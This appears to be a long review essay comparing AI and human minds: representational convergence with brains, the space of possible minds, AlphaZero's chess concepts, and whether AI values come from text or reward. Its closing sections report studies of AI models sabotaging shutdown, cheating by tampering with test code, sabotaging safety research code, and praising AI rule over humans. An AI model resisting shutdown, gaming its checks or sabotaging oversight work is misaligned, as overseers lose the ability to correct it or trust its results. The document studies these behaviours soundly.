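Huh and colleagues expected capable networks to resemble brains, since both have to extract structure from the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share the Platonic representation, networks should resemble them more when the networks are larger, learn a wider range of tasks, or learn from both pictures and text.

Two recent studies tested related ideas using the same set of functional MRI recordings, taken while people looked at thousands of photographs. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons. Each reading covers a small block of tissue containing a great many neurons, so it misses most of the detail in how a brain encodes a picture.

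*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used CKA to compare these recordings with 594 vision networks and 36 language models. Captions for the photographs made it possible to include the language models. Models that performed better tended to be more similar to the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision networks. Vision networks were most similar to visual areas of the brain, and language models were most similar to areas that combine information or process emotion.

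These correlations are hard to interpret because CKA can rise with width by chance. Better language models are often wider, so a correlation based on uncorrected CKA scores would partly reflect the models' size.

During training, the networks' similarity to the brain rose before their performance did. Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher ability. The timing does not establish this, because a network might first learn the broad categories it shares with brains but need other things to do well on tests.

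Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, used a method less affected by width. They reduced each vision network's representation of a picture to 300 numbers, fitted a formula to predict the brain's response from those numbers, and tested it on other pictures. Networks that were better at classifying photographs predicted the brain's response better and were more similar to one another. Their representations of similar pictures also tended to differ in fewer independent ways.

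Part of any brain recording is random and can't be predicted. Yu and colleagues estimated the limit on prediction from how consistently a brain responded to the same picture. In brain areas that respond to the sight of bodies, predictions from the typical network reached about 60% of this limit. The rest of the brain's response was also consistent, but the network did not capture it. The 60% may also overstate the similarity, because the formula used to predict brain responses from the network has 300 adjustable weights and can pick out the useful part of a representation that is otherwise quite different from the brain's.

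Both studies found that, among the models they compared, the more capable ones were more similar to the brain. Drew Linsley and colleagues argued in 2025 that this trend need not continue, because better AI systems are not always better models of biology. Shen and colleagues compare their finding to the separate evolution of camera eyes in vertebrates and octopuses. The comparison only partly fits, because the networks learned from photographs and text that people had produced. Networks and brains can also share an overall plan while differing greatly in their parts, as the sensory circuits of birds and mammals do.

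### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

In the early 20th century, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on, and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to people, but they cannot see red. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Bosch, Sommers and colleagues apply this idea to neural networks as well as animals. They propose that two systems represent the world alike to the extent that they have similar senses, experience, tasks and physical limits, and that no single representation is best for all systems.

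Leaving out information can be an advantage. Bosch and colleagues note that seeing the whole visual field as sharply as its centre would take a brain about ten times larger. An animal fleeing a predator may do better with a quick, blurred impression than with a slow, detailed one. A network trained to tell dog breeds apart will need different features from one trained to find tumours, and neither has a more accurate model of the world overall.

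According to the strongest version of the Platonic view, differences between systems are noise or a sign that the systems have not finished converging. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are systematic. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, while people have three. The Bogong moth has visual neurons that help it steer by the stars. People who learn to read develop a brain region specialised for written words. Many vision networks recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely more on shape.

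Huh and colleagues limited their hypothesis to systems that perform many tasks and receive enough information. The examples from animals do not refute it, because a moth and a person do not receive the same information. Networks that process the same photographs as people but rely on different features are a more serious problem for the hypothesis. But in 2021 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that training on far more images had made networks about as robust as people to many kinds of distortion, though the networks still tended to make different mistakes from people.

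Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal. An animal can detect a solid obstacle by sight, touch, whiskers or echoes, so many animals may represent obstacles in some form. They explain such cases as overlaps between many Umwelten. They also suspect that existing comparisons exaggerate how universal representations are, because the networks compared all belong to a human-centred Umwelt. People chose what to photograph, which objects to name and which tasks were worth doing, and they often designed the networks with human vision in mind.

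A weakness of this account is that it could explain almost any result. We can attribute any similarity between two systems to some important overlap in their circumstances, and any difference to one of the many ways their circumstances differed. To make the account testable, researchers would have to state in advance which circumstances matter and how much the two systems share them.

### Observations that would favour each side

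The most useful experiment would vary capability separately from data and tasks. Researchers could train networks at several levels of capability, giving some pairs nearly the same data and tasks and others very different ones. If the similarity of their representations depended mainly on capability, even between networks with little training in common, this would support Huh and colleagues. If it depended mainly on how much the data and tasks overlapped, and hardly increased with capability when there was little overlap, this would support Bosch and colleagues.

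A strong test would include networks trained on sources unlike human photographs and text, such as bat echoes or smells, and towards goals that matter to other animals. Bosch and colleagues expect such networks to form separate clusters. The Platonic hypothesis would allow large differences while the inputs carry different information. But there would be strong evidence against it if highly capable networks with rich, overlapping information about the same events still organised those events differently.

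The results on large sets of pictures currently fit the Umwelt view better, since vision networks order fine details much as one another do, and so do language models, but the two groups order them differently. This would change if more capable networks of both kinds agreed across groups almost as closely as they do within each group. Any remaining differences would look like incomplete convergence if they varied at random between training runs and shrank as networks improved, but like adaptations if researchers could predict them from what a network senses and does.

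Brain recordings from other species could provide a further test. On the Umwelt view, a network trained on human photographs should resemble a human visual system more closely than a bee's, and a network trained on what a bee sees and needs to do should resemble the bee's more closely. If both networks instead grew more similar to both brains as they became more capable, that would favour the Platonic view. The test might be harder to interpret for a very large network trained on everything. Bosch and colleagues suggest that such a network could contain many Umwelten at once, in which case only part of it would resemble any particular animal's brain.

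## AI trained on human text and AI trained without it

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that nobody can say what artificial minds in general will be like. Humans share one ancestry and one kind of brain, so their minds cover only a tiny part of the range of possible minds. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which inherited the same enzyme for making ATP. Even counting only minds that can be described in a trillion bits or fewer, there are about 2^(10¹²) of them. Any one of them could disprove a claim that all minds do something, or prove a claim that at least one does.

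In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman described such a space in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, which proposed surveying what different systems can do instead of asking which of them have minds. He expected to find many boundaries between systems, rather than a single dividing line or a smooth scale. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) fills Sloman's space with the minds that evolved on Earth, alien minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats each mind as software and concludes that there are infinitely many possible minds.

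The size of the space says little about which minds will exist, because nobody picks them at random. If T is a training process, the chance that it produces a mind with property X is

P(X | T) = the sum of P(m | T) over every mind m that has X

If a process nearly always produces one of a few similar minds, a trait those minds share may be almost certain to appear even though countless possible minds lack it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a related point in 2024. Neural networks generalise, even though the vast majority of the ways they could fit their training examples would give useless answers to new ones. Counting those possibilities would wrongly lead us to expect that networks never generalise.

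In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues showed how uneven the sampling can be by repeatedly giving random connection strengths to a small neural network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one output. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, ways to assign an output to each of the 128 combinations of inputs. If all these assignments were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly never produce the same one twice, but some simple ones came up repeatedly.

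This reply does not refute all of Yudkowsky's argument. He also warned against generalising about all minds, and urged people to work out how a particular mind's makeup causes its behaviour. Uneven sampling favours minds that suit the network's design, data and task, and these need not be humanlike. For today's AI systems, people chose the design, the data and the task.

### Designs that evolution never tried

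Engineers can build things that evolution could not produce, since their designs do not have to grow from an embryo or descend from ancestors that all survived. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, ask whether this makes alien minds possible and answer "Yes and no". Artificial systems can differ from biology in many ways, but the same designs keep appearing in both brains and machines, so only a limited number of designs may work.

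One of their examples is the threshold unit, which adds up its inputs and becomes active only if the total is high enough. Another is the layered processing of images, in which early layers detect edges and later ones combine them into shapes. Their third example is wiring. If we take a block of N units from a brain or a computer chip, the number of connections C between the block and the rest of the system follows roughly

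C = kN^p

where k is the average number of connections per unit and p is about 0.8 in both. A block ten times larger therefore has only about 6.3 times as many outside connections, which saves space and material.

Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled their threshold unit on the neuron in 1943, and artificial networks inherited that design. Engineers also borrowed the layered plan from studies of vision, but in many networks the early units learned to detect edges without being designed to. Solé and Seoane suggest that this happens because edges are the most prominent features of natural images. The wiring rule is the strongest evidence, because chip designers were trying to save wire and had no need to copy a brain.

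Solé and Seoane also draw on the biologist Pere Alberch, who noticed that deformed embryos fall into a limited number of types. The embryos die, so natural selection cannot have shaped these types, and the limits must come from how bodies develop. By analogy, the range of alien minds might be limited too. But the embryos all inherited a programme of development, which neural networks lack. In 2022 Solé and Seoane expected that complex artificial minds would need bodies and an evolutionary process, and listed language and generalisation among the things deep networks lacked. Language models have since acquired both abilities without a body or an evolutionary process.

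### What a language model inherits

Language models learn from trillions of words of human writing, so they take in many accidents of human culture along with its knowledge. They count in tens, probably because people have ten fingers, and they divide time into seven-day weeks. Models trained on the writing of a species with eight fingers might count in eights.

A language model is therefore not an independent run of evolution. A model trained on human text will make jokes whether nearly all intelligent species make them or only humans do, so its jokes are not evidence for either possibility. Language models from rival companies are not independent of each other either, because the companies train them on much of the same text.

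The likeness between a language model and a person is closest to what biologists call parallelism, in which lineages use the same inherited machinery to evolve similar traits separately. In crustaceans, for example, front legs repeatedly became feeding appendages. But a language model receives the products of human minds instead of the machinery, and training has to find some machinery that can reproduce them. In that respect the model is more like a spider that mimics ants. Some of these spiders hold up their front legs to look like antennae, though their bodies are built differently from an ant's.

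The biologist Michael Levin, in *The Space Of Possible Minds*, calls language models "chimeras", trained on what people have created in order to imitate people. He does not think this separates them sharply from humans. Children also repeat words before they understand them and talk about things they have never experienced, and adults get most of their knowledge from others. So learning from culture does not prove that a mind is only an imitation. But children learn with a human brain, and they feel hunger and fear before they can speak. They inherit from other people through genes as well as culture, while a language model inherits only through culture and its designers' choices.

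### Games learned without human examples

Some game-playing programs learned from human games, while others learned without them. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. It had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues described in 2017, started with only the rules of Go. It played random moves at first, and training reinforced the moves that led to wins. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

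AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people had learned about Go over thousands of years. After a few hours it was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. Later it found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, but it eventually preferred variations that professionals had not known. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, which are long zigzag chases that end in a capture, but AlphaGo Zero learned them surprisingly late.

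Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught version did, but within 24 hours the self-taught version was beating it. Since the two had the same design, training on human games explains why the network was more humanlike and, in the end, a weaker player.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess. Its training took nine hours and 44 million games. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games and lost 6. During training it found the twelve most popular human openings without having seen them, though it did not keep them all. For example, it often played the French Defence early on but had nearly abandoned it by the end.

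AlphaZero is a purer case of convergence than any language model because its starting state A contained no human chess knowledge. People still designed its network and invented the game that served as its environment E. Its results therefore show which ideas the rules of chess favour, but not whether another species would invent chess.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Tom McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero in 2022. They gave the network about 100,000 positions and recorded the activity in each layer at many stages of training. They then tested whether a simple formula could use that activity to predict things a human player would notice, such as king safety or whether a piece was under threat. For many concepts it could, and the accuracy rose sharply over a fairly short part of the training. AlphaZero's relative values for the pieces also settled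 close to those in chess books, where a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

The former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of its training. He thought that it learned the value of the pieces first, then the safety of the king, and later which attacks were worth a sacrifice. People learn in roughly the same order. AlphaZero's openings developed less like those of human players. In early recorded games, nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn, and players tried more alternatives over the centuries. AlphaZero began by trying all the first moves about equally and then narrowed its choice.

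McGrath and colleagues also trained AlphaZero again from different random starting points. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, Black has two main replies. Half the versions strongly preferred one reply and half the other. The researchers concluded that there is more than one kind of good chess player. As in Lenski's flasks, overall performance was repeatable, but some details depended on chance.

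This method can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for, and the information it finds in a network may play no part in the network's choice of moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) therefore searched for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity that could explain why it chose one line of play over another. They kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human games and they could teach it to another AI system.

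They then tested four leading grandmasters. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
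| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 46%. The improvement is encouraging, but each person was tested on only a few puzzles, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The new puzzles may also have been easier. The result shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but it doesn't show how much, because Schut and colleagues had already discarded concepts that another AI system could not learn.

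In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness mattered because in one continuation White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, then carries on developing pieces. Provoking a pawn move is familiar, but players learn early not to trade a queen for less valuable pieces. In another puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a pawn near its own king, a move one grandmaster called "not natural".

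So people already knew most of the ideas, but AlphaZero gave more weight to space and active pieces, and less to recovering lost material or quickly making the king safe. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn in advance which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero had no such habits. Teaching people AlphaZero's concepts did not always work. On one concept, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move before the lesson but failed to do so in a new puzzle afterwards.

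### Humanlike answers from different methods

Language models can behave very much like people. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in psychology experiments. The new model, Centaur, predicted the choices of other participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. But a system can predict human behaviour in typical experiments without having human limits. Critics, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, pointed out that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven.

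In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied the methods behind such behaviour in one of the company's Claude models. They built an easier-to-interpret substitute for parts of the model, traced which components influenced one another, and tested the results by suppressing components in the original. When the model added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once. One estimated that the answer was around 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that the answer must end in 5. Together they gave 95.

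When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from human text, where it is common. But text rarely describes how to add two numbers inside a neural network, so the model had to develop its own method during training.

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found another unfamiliar method of addition in three other language models. These models arrange numbers along a kind of spiral and add them partly by combining rotations, which schools don't teach. The spiral repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, which fits the human habit of counting in tens that the models inherited.

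Another of Claude's methods looks more like one a human poet might use. The Anthropic researchers found that when Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, it had an internal representation of a candidate for the final word before it began the second line. When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason. But people taught the school method do use it, at least on paper, so a language model's description of its reasoning is especially weak evidence that it reasons like the people it learned from.

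### New constructions and reused ideas

A model trained on human text is not limited to human ideas. On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is very hard to find an approximate solution even slightly better than the one a standard method gives. Proofs in this field often depend on a code that repeats information so heavily that a checker can test it by reading a few symbols. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the AI had invented "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones researchers normally use, with a "crazy recursive construction".

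She called the authors "the aliens" and expected to learn a lot from them, much as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. But the proof depends on human mathematics. It cites much earlier work, though she found many of the citations irrelevant. She also thought there might be another proof using a more natural code. Some of the strangeness may come from the writing, which was so poor that she needed an AI model to help her read it. People were also still making progress of their own. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), rumours of the AI proof led three computer scientists to hurry out a milestone result.

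Tests of ordinary research give a different impression. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had scored the leading models at 65% in October, and the best reached 82% in November. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had not seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, even after experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

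These findings are compatible because the released proofs were all successes, while Epoch AI also counted failures. Feedback may matter even more than this difference in what was counted. A computer can check whether each step of a proof is valid, just as the rules of Go determine who has won, so a system can try strange ideas and keep the ones that work. There is no comparable check for whether a research question is worth asking. Where feedback is weak, a model has to rely more on what people have already written. If this explanation is right, AI should differ most from human thought in subjects where success is easy to check.

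### Aims that serve almost any goal

AlphaZero also provides a simple example of motives. Its one goal in every position is to get the best result. Schut and colleagues distinguish this from the temporary goals it takes on along the way, such as capturing a piece or controlling more of the board. Philosophers call the first kind of goal final and the second instrumental.

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some instrumental aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, would help an AI achieve almost any final aim. Whether an AI wants to cure a disease or win at chess, it has a reason to avoid shutdown if it is more likely to reach its goal by continuing to run. The reason disappears if another system would do the job just as well, and an AI that cares about people's ability to stop it could have a stronger reason to allow shutdown.

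Such aims could make very different minds behave alike, but their motives would still differ. Evolution gave people a fear of death that they feel even when staying alive serves no other goal. An AI might resist shutdown only to finish a task, and lose all interest in its survival once the task was done.

In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was also instructed to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested that the model had received conflicting instructions, and found that it complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Palisade later reported that some other models still interfered with the shutdown despite explicit instructions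 to allow it. For o3, at least, the behaviour looks more like an effort to complete the task than a wish to survive.

### Whether values come from text or from reward

The argument that AI could inherit human values is based on how language models learn. To predict what people will write, a model has to represent what they want, fear and approve of. Further training turns it into an assistant with a stable character, and the easiest characters to produce may be ones it has already learned to represent from human writing. An AI made this way could have values much closer to human ones than a mind picked at random from all possible minds would.

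Experiments support at least part of this, showing that what people write about AI can affect how an AI behaves. In January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues reported training several language models on text with different amounts of writing about AI. Adding documents in which AI behaved well reduced the rate of harmful choices in their tests from 45% to 9%, while adding documents in which it behaved badly raised the rate. The differences shrank during later training but did not disappear.

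Human text contains villains as well as decent people, so a model trained on it can inherit the villains' values. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers praised the idea of AI ruling over humans. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. OpenAI researchers later traced much of this behaviour to a pattern of activity inside the model that, in ordinary text, was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the extra training seems to have led the model to act like a kind of person found in its training text.

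The opposing case is that training by reward can replace whatever the text supplied. In such training, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader or another judge scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well, including cheating. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that measured its speed. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, it answered no every time. It had learned from human text what people want, but this did not stop it from cheating.

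Reward can also remove values that developers have added. In February 2026, Mark Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft weakened the safety training of 15 models by rewarding them for complying with a single request, to write a fake news article that could cause panic. One model's compliance with a varied set of harmful requests rose from 13% to 93%. However, developers mostly train models to refuse such requests after the models have learned from text, so the experiment shows that this later training is fragile, not that reward erased what the models had learned about people.

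An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 suggests how the two influences interact. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reward on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When the instructions during training said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

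This model learned to cheat because cheating was rewarded, but the other behavior that followed probably depended on what it had learned from people. In human writing, someone who breaks the rules by cheating is often untrustworthy in other ways, while someone who has permission to do the same thing is not. Reward may therefore determine the direction of current language models' values, while much of the content comes from human text.

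More reward training could change that balance. AlphaGo began with human games, yet in its second game against Lee it played a move that it estimated a human would choose only once in 10,000 times. Language models show small signs of similar drift. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported that o3's written reasoning had begun to use ordinary English words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" in ways that people do not. Neither example shows a change in values, because the o3 finding concerns vocabulary and AlphaGo had no values beyond winning. To find out whether aims also drift, researchers would need to give copies of one model increasing amounts of reward training and compare what each copy pursues when nobody is scoring it.
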